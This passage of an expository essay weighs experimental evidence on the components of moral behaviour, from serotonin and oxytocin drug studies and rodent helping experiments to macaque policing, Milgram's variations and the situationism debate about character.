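Neurons release serotonin in almost every part of the brain, where it acts on more than a dozen types of receptor. It influences sleep, appetite and mood as well as responses to punishment. A drug that raises serotonin therefore alters many processes at once, and changes in one chemical system can affect others. Low and high doses of the same drug can also have opposite effects. Researchers also disagree about how much oxytocin from a nasal spray reaches the brain.

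This makes drugs a poor tool for identifying components, but researchers can still learn something by measuring several abilities in the same people. In the 2015 experiment, citalopram changed the price people put on a shock but apparently not their pain thresholds or loss aversion. That is a fairly narrow measured effect for a drug that acts so broadly, but the researchers tested only a few other abilities, and the drug might have changed many that they did not measure.

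### Could drugs make people more moral?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008, and in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, that humanity should look for biomedical ways to improve moral behaviour. They claim that human moral psychology evolved in small groups, so people care mostly about those close to them and about the near future. But modern technology lets a few people kill millions and lets billions damage the climate together, and moral education has not kept up with these dangers. Since altruism and the sense of fairness have a biological basis, Persson and Savulescu conclude that drugs or other treatments might strengthen them, and they cite the experiments on oxytocin and serotonin as early signs that this is possible.

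The philosopher John Harris objects that people must be free to do wrong for their good behaviour to have any moral value. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who already finds cruelty unthinkable is no less free than anybody else. Harris and Sarah Chan also doubt that citalopram improves anyone. People who take it are less willing to kill one person to save many, and if saving the many is right, the drug makes their judgement worse. Harris and Chan think education, good examples and moral reasoning are far more reliable.

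Guy Kahane and Savulescu answered in *Normal Human Variation* (2015) that this objection supports intervention. If raising serotonin makes people's moral judgement worse, lowering it might improve their judgement. Serotonin also varies between people, so anyone who thinks its effects are harmful should worry about those whose levels are naturally high. The reply weakens the claim that we should leave brain chemistry alone, but it does not provide a usable treatment. Lower serotonin made people reject more unfair offers and may make them more aggressive, so a drug that improved one judgement could make other behaviour worse.

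In a 2014 commentary on moral enhancement, Crockett pointed out that neurotransmitters have many functions, so a drug aimed at one will affect others. The experiments support this caution. Citalopram made people pay more to protect strangers, but also more to protect themselves. Oxytocin's best-supported effect on trust is limited to distrustful men in anonymous games, and more trust is not always better, since it makes people easier to cheat.

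## Animal experiments

Researchers can alter an animal's brain much more precisely than a pill or a nasal spray alters a person's. They can inject a drug into one small area, switch a chosen group of neurons on or off, or breed animals that lack a particular gene. They can also decide how many animals to alter, and they can often reverse the change. But researchers cannot ask a rat why it did something, so it is often unclear how much the altered behaviour has to do with morality.

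### Rats that avoid shocking a neighbour

Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, trained rats to press either of two levers for a sugar pellet. One lever took about twice as much force as the other. Once the researchers knew which lever a rat preferred, they changed it so that each press also gave a one-second shock to the feet of a second rat, which sat behind a perforated, transparent divider. The first rat could keep using its preferred lever or switch to the other one, which gave no shock.

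Nine of the 24 rats switched significantly, cutting their use of the shock lever by 25% to 80%. About one of the 24 would be expected to appear to switch by chance alone.

| What the preferred lever did | Rats | Rats that switched significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Shocked a cagemate | 24 | 9 |
| Shocked nobody | 14 | 1 |
| Had no effect on the shocks, which came anyway | 8 | 0 |
| Shocked a stranger | 12 | 2 |
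| Shocked a cagemate, when the presser had never felt a shock itself | 14 | 2 |
| Shocked a cagemate but paid two pellets instead of one | 7 | 3 |
| Shocked a cagemate but paid three pellets instead of one | 11 | 0 |

The rats whose choices had no effect on the shocks are an important control. Their neighbours received the same sequences of shocks as the victims of the strongest switchers and showed similar distress, yet none of these rats switched. For a neighbour's pain to change a rat's choices, the pain therefore has to depend on what the rat does.

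About a quarter of the rats initially preferred the stiffer lever, so for some of them switching took less effort. The results show that some rats will give up a preference, or one extra pellet, to avoid shocking a neighbour, but not that rats will work harder for a neighbour's sake. Long practice seemed to remove the effect. As a group, rats that had about 480 extra training trials, and so had a strong and stable preference, did not switch. We would expect this from Cushman's theory, because an action with a long history of reward can keep its value after its consequences change.

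*Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* describes an experiment in which sounds warned rats that a shock threatened either themselves or another rat. The rats pressed a lever less often than usual when the other rat was at risk, and much less often when they were at risk themselves. By contrast, people in Crockett's experiments demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves.

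According to *Exploring rodent prosociality*, Hess and colleagues later repeated the lever experiment with a harder choice. One lever gave food and shocked the neighbour, while the other did neither. Female rats tended to deliver more shocks than males, although the 2020 experiment had found no difference between the sexes.

### Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex

*Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (Carrillo, Han et al., 2019) reports that some neurons in this area fire both when a rat is in pain and when it watches another rat receive shocks. When the researchers silenced the area, rats froze less while watching another rat's shocks but froze as usual at a sound they had learned to fear. The area therefore seems to matter for reacting to another animal's distress rather than for fear in general. However, this is a single dissociation, and the sound may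 have been a stronger trigger than the sight of another rat being shocked.

Hernandez-Lallement's team, from the same laboratory, then tested whether the area affects rats' behaviour. Before each session they injected it with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, in 11 rats, and with salt water in 12 others. The rats given salt water moved away from the shock lever, and those given muscimol did so significantly less. The data were about three times as likely if silencing the area reduces this shift as if it does not, which is modest evidence.

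Silencing the area might also have made the rats too inflexible to change levers for any reason. To check, the researchers turned off the shocks and put three pellets on the less popular lever. The two groups responded similarly, but only 13 rats took this test, too few to rule out a small difference. The researchers kept the area silent throughout the experiment, so we can't tell whether the rats failed to register the neighbour's pain, to learn which lever caused it, or to act on what they had learned.

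Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues warn that a selfish motive could explain why the rats switch levers. A rat that has felt shocks may find its neighbour's reactions frightening and switch levers to stop them, just as rats do to avoid loud noises or bright lights. But a mechanism with a selfish origin can still be a component of moral behaviour. Blair's account of how children learn not to hit people also starts with an attacker who finds the victim's distress unpleasant.

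### Freeing a trapped companion

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported that rats learn to open the door of a narrow tube in which a cagemate is trapped. When a second tube held chocolate, the rats opened both and usually shared the chocolate. Researchers have since disputed whether the free rat is responding to its cagemate's distress or to what *Animal empathy reconsidered* calls a selfish desire for social contact.

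Two findings suggest that rats don't help each other out of a desire for contact. Rats free their cagemates even when a barrier keeps the two apart afterwards. In another experiment, rats could open a door to let a companion out of an adjacent pool. They opened it when the pool contained water but not when it was dry, although opening it would have given them company either way.

*Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* reports that rats given midazolam, an anti-anxiety drug, stopped freeing their cagemates. They still opened a tube to get chocolate, so the drug had not made them too drowsy or clumsy to open the door. The result is evidence against the idea that rats free cagemates out of a desire for contact only if midazolam leaves that desire intact. It is better evidence that the helper's own distress helps motivate the rescue. Lorazepam, a drug in the same family, made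 people more willing to approve of harming someone up close.

Sceptics doubt that the tubes are unpleasant. In *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests*, Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues (2024) repeatedly locked hamsters in a tube for 15 minutes and found that they kept going back into it. Hamsters live in burrows, though, and may like tubes more than rats do. Opening the door may also become a habit or a pleasure in itself. According to *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had released a companion many times kept opening the box when it was empty. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes similar behaviour in mice to interest in the tube, and reports that an injection of oxytocin did not make them open it sooner.

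In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first taught rats to open the door, then found that they opened it more often and faster for a cagemate than when nobody was inside. An interest in tubes therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Given the results with the pool, the trapped animal's condition probably matters too. None of these experiments can show whether rats act out of concern for the cagemate or to end their own discomfort.

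### Mice that tend unconscious companions

Early in 2025, three teams reported that mice try to rouse an anaesthetised companion. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes mice at the University of Southern California that sniffed and groomed the unconscious animal, then bit its mouth and pulled out its tongue. According to Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation*, the mice usually also removed an object that the researchers had put in its mouth.

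Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, found that anaesthetised mice recovered faster when a companion pulled their tongues. Pinching the tongue had the same effect, but pinching a paw or the back did not. They traced a pathway from the tongue to a brain area that controls alertness, and blocking it removed the benefit.

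All three teams also looked for the circuits that drive the helper.

- Cao's team found a pathway from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward. Inhibiting it reduced the tongue dragging and activating it increased the behaviour.
- The USC team identified neurons in the hypothalamus that release oxytocin. According to Discover Magazine's *Watch as These Mice Perform First Aid on Each Other*, activating oxytocin-related neurons made mice tend even strangers, and blocking them reduced the tending of familiar mice.
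- Sun, Wu and Hong, in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, found that the medial amygdala registers that another mouse is unresponsive and drives the grooming of its head.

Later studies describe more circuits. In *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one oxytocin pathway that starts rescue-like behaviour with a short burst of activity and another that keeps it going. A 2026 preprint, *An oxytocin-gated circuit from the hypothalamus silences olfactory tubercle neurons*, describes another pathway as "necessary and sufficient" for grooming anaesthetised mice.

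These findings are compatible if the circuits carry out different steps, such as noticing the companion's state, approaching it and continuing to groom. Blocking any step would then reduce the behaviour, but no single circuit would be responsible for all of it. Activating a circuit can also be sufficient to produce the behaviour only if the rest of the system works. For example, activating a mouse's oxytocin neurons would not make it drag a companion if it could not use its tongue or teeth.

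According to UCLA Health, the circuits that mice use to care for their young also drive them to comfort distressed adults. This finding fits the view that morality draws on general-purpose components. Silencing such a circuit might therefore impair a mouse's parenting as well as its comforting of other adults.

The teams' findings differ on some behaviours. Cao's mice dragged the tongues of living mice but not dead ones, while the USC mice treated dead mice much like unconscious ones. In Cao's experiment, females were less likely to tend strangers than cagemates, while males showed no such difference. The USC team reported that females were more willing than males to tend strangers.

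Researchers also disagree about what the mice are trying to do. Bartal thinks the behaviour reveals an innate, automatic circuit for helping others. Mason, who worked with Bartal on the trapped rats, thinks the mice are merely disturbed and curious. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, attributes the behaviour to the USC team's set-up. The unconscious and dead mice lay on their backs, which mice rarely do, while the sleeping mice used for comparison lay on their bellies. An unusual posture and an open mouth might be enough to trigger ordinary grooming. Arakawa adds that if we credit mice with a wish to save lives, we should also credit them with murderous intent when they eat their young. Placing an anaesthetised mouse on its belly would test the posture explanation.

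The companions' faster recovery does not settle whether the mice intend to help, because a behaviour can benefit another animal without that being its aim. Tending also reduces the helper's own stress, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Mice Display Altruistic Rescue Behavior* (2025). The circuit experiments are good evidence about what produces the behaviour, whatever the mice intend.

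### Prairie voles without the oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles are small rodents that, unlike rats and mice, form lasting pairs and raise their young together. Researchers measure the bond by letting a vole live with a partner and then testing whether it prefers the partner to a stranger. Pair bonding is not moral behaviour, but oxytocin research on voles is a clear example of how two ways of removing a component can give opposite results.

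*The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reviews older experiments in which female voles developed a preference for a male after researchers infused oxytocin into their brains. The preference did not form when the researchers also infused a drug that blocks the oxytocin receptor, the molecule through which oxytocin acts on neurons. These results suggested that voles need the receptor to bond.

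Two groups then used gene editing to breed voles with no working oxytocin receptor. Kristen Berendzen and colleagues let these voles live with a partner for a week and found, to their surprise, that both males and females still preferred the partner. *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, a review by researchers involved in this work, concludes that the receptor is "genetically dispensable" for pair bonding.

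Compensation could explain the conflict. A vole without the gene develops without the receptor from conception, so another system may take over the receptor's role. Vasopressin is a plausible candidate, because blocking one of its receptors also prevents males from bonding. The drug acts on an adult whose brain developed with the oxytocin receptor and has had no time to adjust. If the voles without the gene do compensate, both results are correct, because normal adults use the receptor to bond but voles without it can develop another way.

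But the drug might instead have worked by blocking something else, such as the similar receptors for vasopressin. Two experiments could distinguish these explanations.

| Experiment | If other systems compensate during development | If the drug works by blocking something else |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the receptor gene in a normal adult's brain | Bonding fails | Bonding survives |
| Give the drug to a vole that never had the receptor | Bonding survives | Bonding fails |

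Turning off a gene in an adult has become more practical. *Lentiviral CRISPRa/i in the adult prairie vole brain* (2025) describes a method for turning genes up or down in adult voles without cutting their DNA.

Normal behaviour after a genetic change is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter. However, early loss does not always lead to compensation, as the people with childhood vmPFC damage show.

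The vole results also limit what we can conclude from the mouse experiments. Silencing a circuit in an adult mouse shows that the mouse was using it to tend its companion, but mice born without the circuit might tend their companions in another way.

### Removing the monkeys that stop fights

Researchers can also remove whole animals from a group. Pigtailed macaques live in large groups, where a few powerful monkeys break up others' fights without taking sides. Researchers call this policing. In *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (2006), Flack, Girvan and colleagues studied a captive group of 84 in Georgia. On randomly chosen days over 20 weeks, they confined three of the four adult males indoors for ten hours. The males could still hear the group but had little physical contact with it.

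Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, report that without the three males that policed fights, the other monkeys were more aggressive, bit more often and were more likely to join in one another's attacks. Opponents made friendly contact after about 17% of fights, compared with 25% when the males were present. No other monkey took over the policing.

Measuring the effect on social ties is harder, because removing three monkeys also removes their own ties. If a monkey normally grooms with six others, two of whom are policers, it has four partners left when the policers are gone, even if nobody's behaviour has changed. Flack's team therefore also deleted the three males from the records of ordinary days and compared the remaining group with the group on days when the males were absent. If the monkey had only three partners on those days, the loss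 of the fourth must come from a change in the remaining monkeys' behaviour.

The remaining monkeys had significantly fewer grooming and play partners than in the imaginary group. They also had fewer indirect connections through their partners, and tended to groom and play with others that had a similar number of partners. But the number of partners a monkey sat in contact with hardly changed, and monkeys sat near slightly more of the others, though in tighter cliques.

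This is the clearest experimental case of a group-level property that depends on particular members. A grooming network is a property of the group, since no monkey has one alone. The researchers repeatedly removed the policers and put them back, so a gradual change in the group or the weather is an unlikely explanation. The comparison with the imaginary group shows that the males' absence changed ties between *other* monkeys. When vets removed a low-ranking female because of illness, the group did not become more aggressive or less friendly. Unlike in the traffic ring, where one ordinary driver could replace another without ending the jam, it mattered which members were missing in this group.

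The experiment still removed three powerful males, who may have calmed the group in ways other than policing. One sick female is a poor comparison for them. Flack and colleagues argue that the males were not unusual in other social roles, and that their absence did not set off a struggle for rank. They also say that the policers performed the vast majority of effective interventions. Yet they report an average of 34.5 interventions for the three males and the top-ranking female, and 5.8 for the other 44 adults and near-adults. If these are averages per monkey, the other 44 made more interventions in total (about 255 compared with 138). The presence of powerful males may therefore matter as much as how often they intervene.

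The result comes from a single captive group and may not apply to every species. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* suggests that policing may stabilise only societies in which power is very unequal. The effects of losing a member can also be local. *Matrilineal Behavioral and Physiological Changes following the Removal of a Non-Alpha Matriarch* reports that after a senior female was removed from a group of rhesus macaques, a measure of instability more than tripled within her own family line (from 0.039 to 0.128) but hardly changed in two others (0.017 to 0.018).

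Ten hours may also be too short for a group to compensate. Flack and colleagues say they don't know whether a longer absence would have led the group to reorganise or split up. As with the voles, the effect of removing a component may depend on how long the rest of the system has to adjust.

### Is any of this moral behaviour?

The rats that switched levers and the macaques that stopped fights both behaved morally if moral behaviour only requires acting in a way that protects others, but many philosophers require more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* notes that the dispute is as much about concepts as about evidence, so further experiments alone may not resolve it.

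The primatologist Frans de Waal, who helped to run the macaque experiment, thinks human morality grew out of capacities that other animals share. In *Primates and Philosophers*, he criticises what he calls "Veneer Theory", the idea that morality is a thin layer over a selfish nature. In *Being Nice Is Not a Building Block of Morality*, Flack and de Waal distinguish two layers of human morality, the moral emotions and the capacity for moral judgement and reasoning. On this view, other animals can have some of the building blocks of morality, such as sympathy, without having all of them.

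De Waal (2013) argues that animals also have norms, which he defines as adherence to an ideal or standard. Primates make up after fights, protest when they receive less than others and break up fights between third parties, which he interprets as correcting departures from an ideal of social harmony. The definition may be too broad, since a thermostat also corrects departures from a standard. De Waal could reply that primates, unlike thermostats, care about the result, but caring about peace is different from thinking that others *ought* to keep it.

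The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects to defining morality by its typical results, such as helping and sharing. Mihailov explains that she thinks such definitions leave out "normative self-government", the capacity to be moved by the judgement that one ought to do something. A rat that changes levers because it finds squealing unpleasant does not govern itself in this sense, however much its neighbour benefits. Philip Kitcher accepts that other animals have precursors of morality but holds that a crucial change happened only in the human line. Mark Rowlands argues that an animal can act morally if its emotions reliably respond to what is good or bad for others, even if it never reflects on those emotions.

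We can still learn something about human morality from the experiments even if Korsgaard is right. Finding other people's pain unpleasant may be part of what makes people act on their moral judgements, and researchers can study that component in rats. But the experiments cannot disrupt self-government, because nobody has shown that rats or macaques have it.

Evidence of a norm would be stronger if an animal enforced a rule when it had nothing to gain. Policing comes closest, because the animals that intervene in fights take neither side. But the three male macaques had joined the group two years earlier and had probably fathered some of its infants, so they had their own reasons to want peace.

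## Changing the situation or training the person

Injuries, electric currents, drugs and gene editing act directly on the brain, but psychologists can also change moral behaviour by changing a person's circumstances or training an ability. Their experiments test whether people have lasting moral dispositions for components to produce, as much of the other evidence assumes. If a person's honesty varied at random from one situation to the next, there would be no honest disposition for an injury to remove.

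### Honesty in schoolchildren

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat or steal with apparently no risk of getting caught. In some tests, children marked their own answers without knowing that the researchers had already copied them. In others, they could cheat at party games or pocket a coin.

A child who cheated on one test was only slightly more likely than other children to cheat on a different kind of test. The average correlation was about 0.23, so behaviour on one test accounts for only about 5% of the variation on another. Supervision also mattered. Time magazine reported that when May tested 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, 3% cheated while teachers watched closely, and the cheaters did so when the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention.

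Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of specific habits. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed their data and found that a single underlying factor could account for roughly two-fifths of the variation. That is too much for the habits to be unrelated, but it leaves most of the variation to other causes.

### Seminarians in a hurry

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes the best-known experiment on how being in a hurry affects helping. The participants were students at Princeton Theological Seminary. An assistant asked each student to walk to another building and record a short talk. Some were to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help a robbery victim whom two religious officials have ignored. The others were to speak about careers for seminary graduates. The assistant told some students that they were late,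 others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

| How much of a hurry | Students | Students who offered help |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| Some | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| A lot | 10 | 1 (10%) |

The famous contrast between 63% and 10% comes from only 18 people, based on group sizes worked out from the paper's percentages and average scores. The effect of hurry was statistically significant, but its true size could be much smaller or larger than the difference between those percentages.

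The topic of the talk had no statistically significant effect. Among students preparing to talk about the Good Samaritan, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others. An experiment with 40 people could easily miss a real difference of that size, and the psychologist Anthony Greenwald objected in 1975 that the data did not justify concluding that the parable makes no difference.

Darley and Batson think hurry affected the students in two ways. Some did not see the scene as calling for a moral decision until they thought about it later, which was a failure of what James Rest calls moral sensitivity. Others arrived anxious, having apparently decided not to stop because the assistant was depending on them to be on time. These students faced a conflict between two obligations. The same instruction therefore seems to have worked through different processes in different people, which could not be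 learned from counting who stopped.

The students' scores on three measures of religiousness did not predict whether they helped. But among the 16 who helped, those who saw religion as a search for meaning tended to offer more tentative help. Others, particularly those with strictly orthodox beliefs, insisted on taking the man for coffee or telling him about Christ, although he said he only needed to rest. Darley and Batson suggest that circumstances control the snap decision to help, while personality has more influence on how a person helps.

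### Milgram's variations

In the early 1960s, at Yale University, Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order participants to give a man electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, the participant could hear him screaming from another room. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, 80% of participants continued to at least 270 volts, by which point he was demanding to be released, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

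Milgram then varied the situation.

| Situation | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Victim in another room | 65% |
| Victim in the same room | 40% |
| Participant had to press the victim's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gave orders by telephone | About 20% |
| Two other people giving shocks (actors) refused to continue | 10% |
| Two experimenters gave contradictory orders | 0% |

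Most versions tested 40 people. Participants' attitudes to hurting people were probably much the same across the rows, yet the proportion who fully obeyed ranged from none to nearly two-thirds.

For ethical reasons, nobody has recently repeated Milgram's whole procedure. Jerry Burger reported in 2009 that 70% of his participants were willing to continue past 150 volts, when the victim first demands to stop, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. In a Polish experiment from 2017, 72 of 80 people went as far as the tenth switch, the highest in that version. These experiments suggest that people still obey orders like Milgram's at first, but they don't show how many would go to 450 volts.

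A more serious problem is that Milgram's participants may not have believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues examined his records and reported in 2020 that people who believed the victim was in pain were more likely to disobey. If so, the 65% figure exaggerates how many people will knowingly torture a stranger. Participants' doubts could also explain some of the differences between versions of the experiment, because they may have found a victim in the same room more convincing as well as harder to hurt.

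### The case against character

The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments like these to argue that most people lack traits such as compassion and honesty as we usually understand them, a view called situationism. A trait in their sense is stable, meaning the person behaves the same way whenever a similar situation recurs, and consistent, meaning the behaviour extends to very different situations that call for the same trait. They accept that people can be stable, so that someone might always be honest in court but often lie in a bar. Doris calls such narrow tendencies local traits.

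Harman and Doris question whether people behave consistently across situations. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) begins with a caller leaving a phone booth just as a woman drops a folder of papers. In the experiment behind this example, 88% of people who had just found a dime in the phone helped pick up the papers, compared with 4% of those who had not. In another experiment, 70% of people who were alone tried to help a woman who seemed to have been hurt in the next room, but only 7% did so when they were with a stranger who ignored her cries. Harman and Doris argue that a compassionate person should help in all of these cases, so compassion cannot be common.

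This argument is weaker than the experiments make it seem. Other researchers have had trouble repeating the result with the dime. The laboratory findings on bystanders also give a gloomy picture of how often victims get help, but Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of 219 public conflicts recorded by security cameras in three countries. Most bystanders still did nothing, since fewer than four of the roughly 16 present at each incident intervened.

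Some defenders of character also question what the experiments measure, arguing that people were responding sensibly to competing demands. A hurried seminarian had promised to be somewhere, and keeping a promise is also a moral consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) answers that some seminarians did not register the man's need, so they could not have weighed it against their promise, and that nobody would give the lack of a dime as a reason for not helping.

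Another reply is that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle thought, so we should expect most people to fail these tests. This reply defends virtue as an ideal but concedes Harman and Doris's claim about most people. The philosopher Christian Miller suggests that most people have mixed traits, which apply across many situations but combine good tendencies with bad ones. For example, a person might reliably want to relieve suffering but also fear embarrassment, and so help when alone but hesitate beside a calm stranger.

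The disagreement is narrower than it may seem, because both sides now accept that people differ in their dispositions and that behaviour depends on both the person and the situation. Harman wrote in 1999 that there was no evidence that people have character traits "in the relevant sense", as the abstract on PhilArchive puts it, but a decade later he said that social psychology does not show that there are no character traits.

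### Behaviour over many occasions

A correlation of 0.23 between two tests is low partly because any single act is a poor measure of a person. A generally honest child may cheat once because the test is unusually hard. Averaging over many tests reduces the influence of such accidents. If the average correlation between single tests is *r*, the expected correlation between the average scores on two different sets of *k* tests is

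*R* = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

| Tests in each set | Expected correlation when *r* = 0.23 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.86 |

Someone who knew a child's average on 20 tests could therefore predict the child's average on another 20 fairly well, but not what the child would do on the next test. The psychologist J. Philippe Rushton pointed out the benefit of averaging in Hartshorne and May's own data. Their single tests of altruism correlated at only about 0.20 with one another, but the combined score from five of them correlated at 0.61 with the child's reputation among teachers and classmates.

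That is also evidence that people who know someone can judge their character. Reputation has its own biases, but it is based on far more occasions than an experiment is. Kathryn Bollich, Doris and others (2016) later recorded everyday conduct directly. They fitted 186 people with devices that recorded snippets of sound over one or two weekends, and counted behaviours such as showing sympathy or gratitude. Differences between people in these behaviours were about as stable as differences in how often they used ordinary words such as prepositions.

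The psychologist William Fleeson concludes in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that both sides were right. Traits do not strongly predict what someone does at a given moment, but they predict typical behaviour over long periods very well, which is what matters for moral dispositions.

Personality questionnaires also predict dishonesty to some extent. One trait, Honesty-Humility, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. *Does moral commitment predict resistance to corruption?* reports that people who scored higher on it cheated less across six studies with different tasks. In *The correlation of honesty-humility and learning goals with academic cheating*, the trait's correlation with students' cheating was −0.31. By comparison, the correlation between hurry and whether the seminarians helped was −0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation. The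 situation's effect was therefore not much larger than the trait's, although the students reported their own cheating, and a tendency to describe themselves consistently in both questionnaires may have inflated the correlation.

In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler reported on more than 2,500 people who answered questions about nine unpleasant traits, including psychopathy, narcissism, spitefulness and sadism. People who scored high on one trait tended to score high on the others, and a single factor, which the researchers called D, accounted for much of the overlap. They define D as a tendency to pursue one's own benefit at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so.

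D is good evidence that callous and selfish tendencies go together, so "moral disposition" is more than a label for unrelated habits. It is weaker evidence that a single component produces them. Suppose spitefulness depends on low empathy and high anger, while narcissism depends on low empathy and a need for admiration. The two traits would correlate because both depend on low empathy, but damaging or repairing the process behind empathy would not remove either trait entirely.

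The way a person's behaviour varies between situations can be part of their character. The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda studied children at a summer camp and found that each child had a fairly stable pattern of aggression. One child might lash out when other children teased him but stay calm when an adult warned him, while another might do the reverse. Mischel and Shoda explain these patterns by each child's beliefs, goals and ways of interpreting events. On this view, a person's behaviour can change between situations without any change in personality.

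### Mental load and time pressure

Hurry can affect many processes at once, as in the seminarian study. Researchers have tried to target one process by keeping people's minds busy or giving them too little time to think. If the dual-process theory is right, this should weaken deliberate reasoning and leave quick emotional reactions mostly intact.

Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig reported in 2011 that people under time pressure were less likely to approve the sacrifice in the hardest sacrificial dilemmas. A later experiment by Gustav Tinghög and colleagues, with over 1,400 participants, found no such effect. The participants also divided money between themselves and various charities, and neither time pressure nor an extra mental task changed how much they gave.

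The best-known experiments on giving initially had a more hopeful result. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak put people in groups of four, gave each of them 40 cents and let them contribute to a shared pot. The researchers doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each cent contributed earned the group two cents but returned only half a cent to the contributor. People who decided within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait at least ten seconds, which suggests that cooperation comes naturally and reflection makes people selfish.

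Twenty-one laboratories repeated one of these experiments in 2017, following a plan they had registered in advance. The table shows how much more the hurried group contributed, in percentage points.

| People included in the analysis | Original experiment | 21 replications |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |

About 66% of people in the hurried group missed the deadline, and the original analysis left such people out. Excluding them can create an effect where none exists. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and contribute 80% of their money, while the rest decide slowly and contribute 40%. If time pressure changes nobody's behaviour, the average is 60% in both groups. But if researchers exclude the slow people from the hurried group, its average rises to 80%, and time pressure seems to have made people more generous.

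The replications are strong evidence against a sizeable average effect of this kind of time pressure. They are weaker evidence about what happens when people decide in under ten seconds, because most participants missed the deadline. A 2020 meta-analysis by Amanda Kvarven and colleagues covered 82 experiments with about 29,000 people, including experiments that encouraged intuition in other ways. It found a small overall effect on cooperation, which disappeared when the researchers left out six experiments that told people to rely on their emotions.

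An average effect near zero could hide opposite effects in different people. *Intuition or Deliberation?*, a paper on adolescent honesty, argues that people high in Honesty-Humility tell the truth by default, while people low in it lie by default and become more honest when they stop to think. If hurrying made the first group 10 points more honest and the second 10 points less honest, a sample with equal numbers of each would show no average change. To detect the two effects, researchers would have to measure Honesty-Humility as well as hurry people.

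### Training one ability at a time

Mental load is meant to weaken a process for a few minutes, while training is meant to strengthen one over weeks or months. The neuroscientist Tania Singer led the largest attempt to train separate social abilities, the ReSource project in Germany. More than 300 adults took part, and the full programme lasted nine months, with three months for each module.

- The attention module, called Presence, taught people to focus on their breathing and on sensations in the body.
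- The compassion module, called Affect, used exercises in kindness and gratitude, and conversations in which partners described difficult emotions while the other listened.
- The perspective-taking module, called Perspective, taught people to observe their own thoughts and work out how others see a situation.

Two groups began with the attention module and then took the other two in opposite orders. A third group did only the compassion module, and a fourth did no training but took the same tests. This design let the researchers compare the modules. If any long course with friendly teachers made people kinder, all three modules should have had about the same effect.

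Anne Böckler and colleagues reported in 2018 that only the compassion module reliably increased altruistically motivated behaviour, such as giving money to strangers or charity. None of the modules reliably increased norm-driven behaviour, such as punishing unfair players. In another analysis, Fynn-Mathis Trautwein and colleagues found that perspective training improved mentalising, the ability to work out what others think, while compassion training did not. Training can therefore improve either generosity or mentalising without improving the other.

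A selective gain like this is evidence for separable components in the same way as a selective loss after brain damage, because other abilities stay the same. The ReSource results resemble a double dissociation, since two kinds of training each improve what the other leaves unchanged. They also match the evidence from psychopathy, where people can understand others without caring about them.

Training and damage can still give different answers about the same component. Suppose helping depends on whichever of two abilities is weaker:

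helping = the smaller of compassion and mentalising

Suppose a person's helping equals the lower of their compassion and mentalising scores. If their compassion is 3 and their mentalising is 5, their helping is 3. Raising mentalising to 6 makes no difference, while raising compassion to 4 raises helping to 4. But an injury that cut mentalising to 2 would reduce helping to 2. So if training an ability doesn't improve behaviour, that doesn't show people can do without the ability, because they may already have had enough of it.

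The compassion result also has a more ordinary explanation. The exercises encouraged kindness, so participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and acted on it. People who volunteer for months of meditation are also unusual. A 2018 meta-analysis by Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil found that meditation increased compassion only in studies where a co-author had taught the course or the comparison group had done nothing. ReSource avoids an inactive comparison group by comparing active modules, but its participants still knew which ability they were practising.

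Training may also change the brain. Sofie Valk and colleagues (2017) reported that cortical thickness changed in different areas after different ReSource training modules. An experiment that targets either a psychological process or brain tissue can therefore end up changing both.

### One change in conduct, several possible causes

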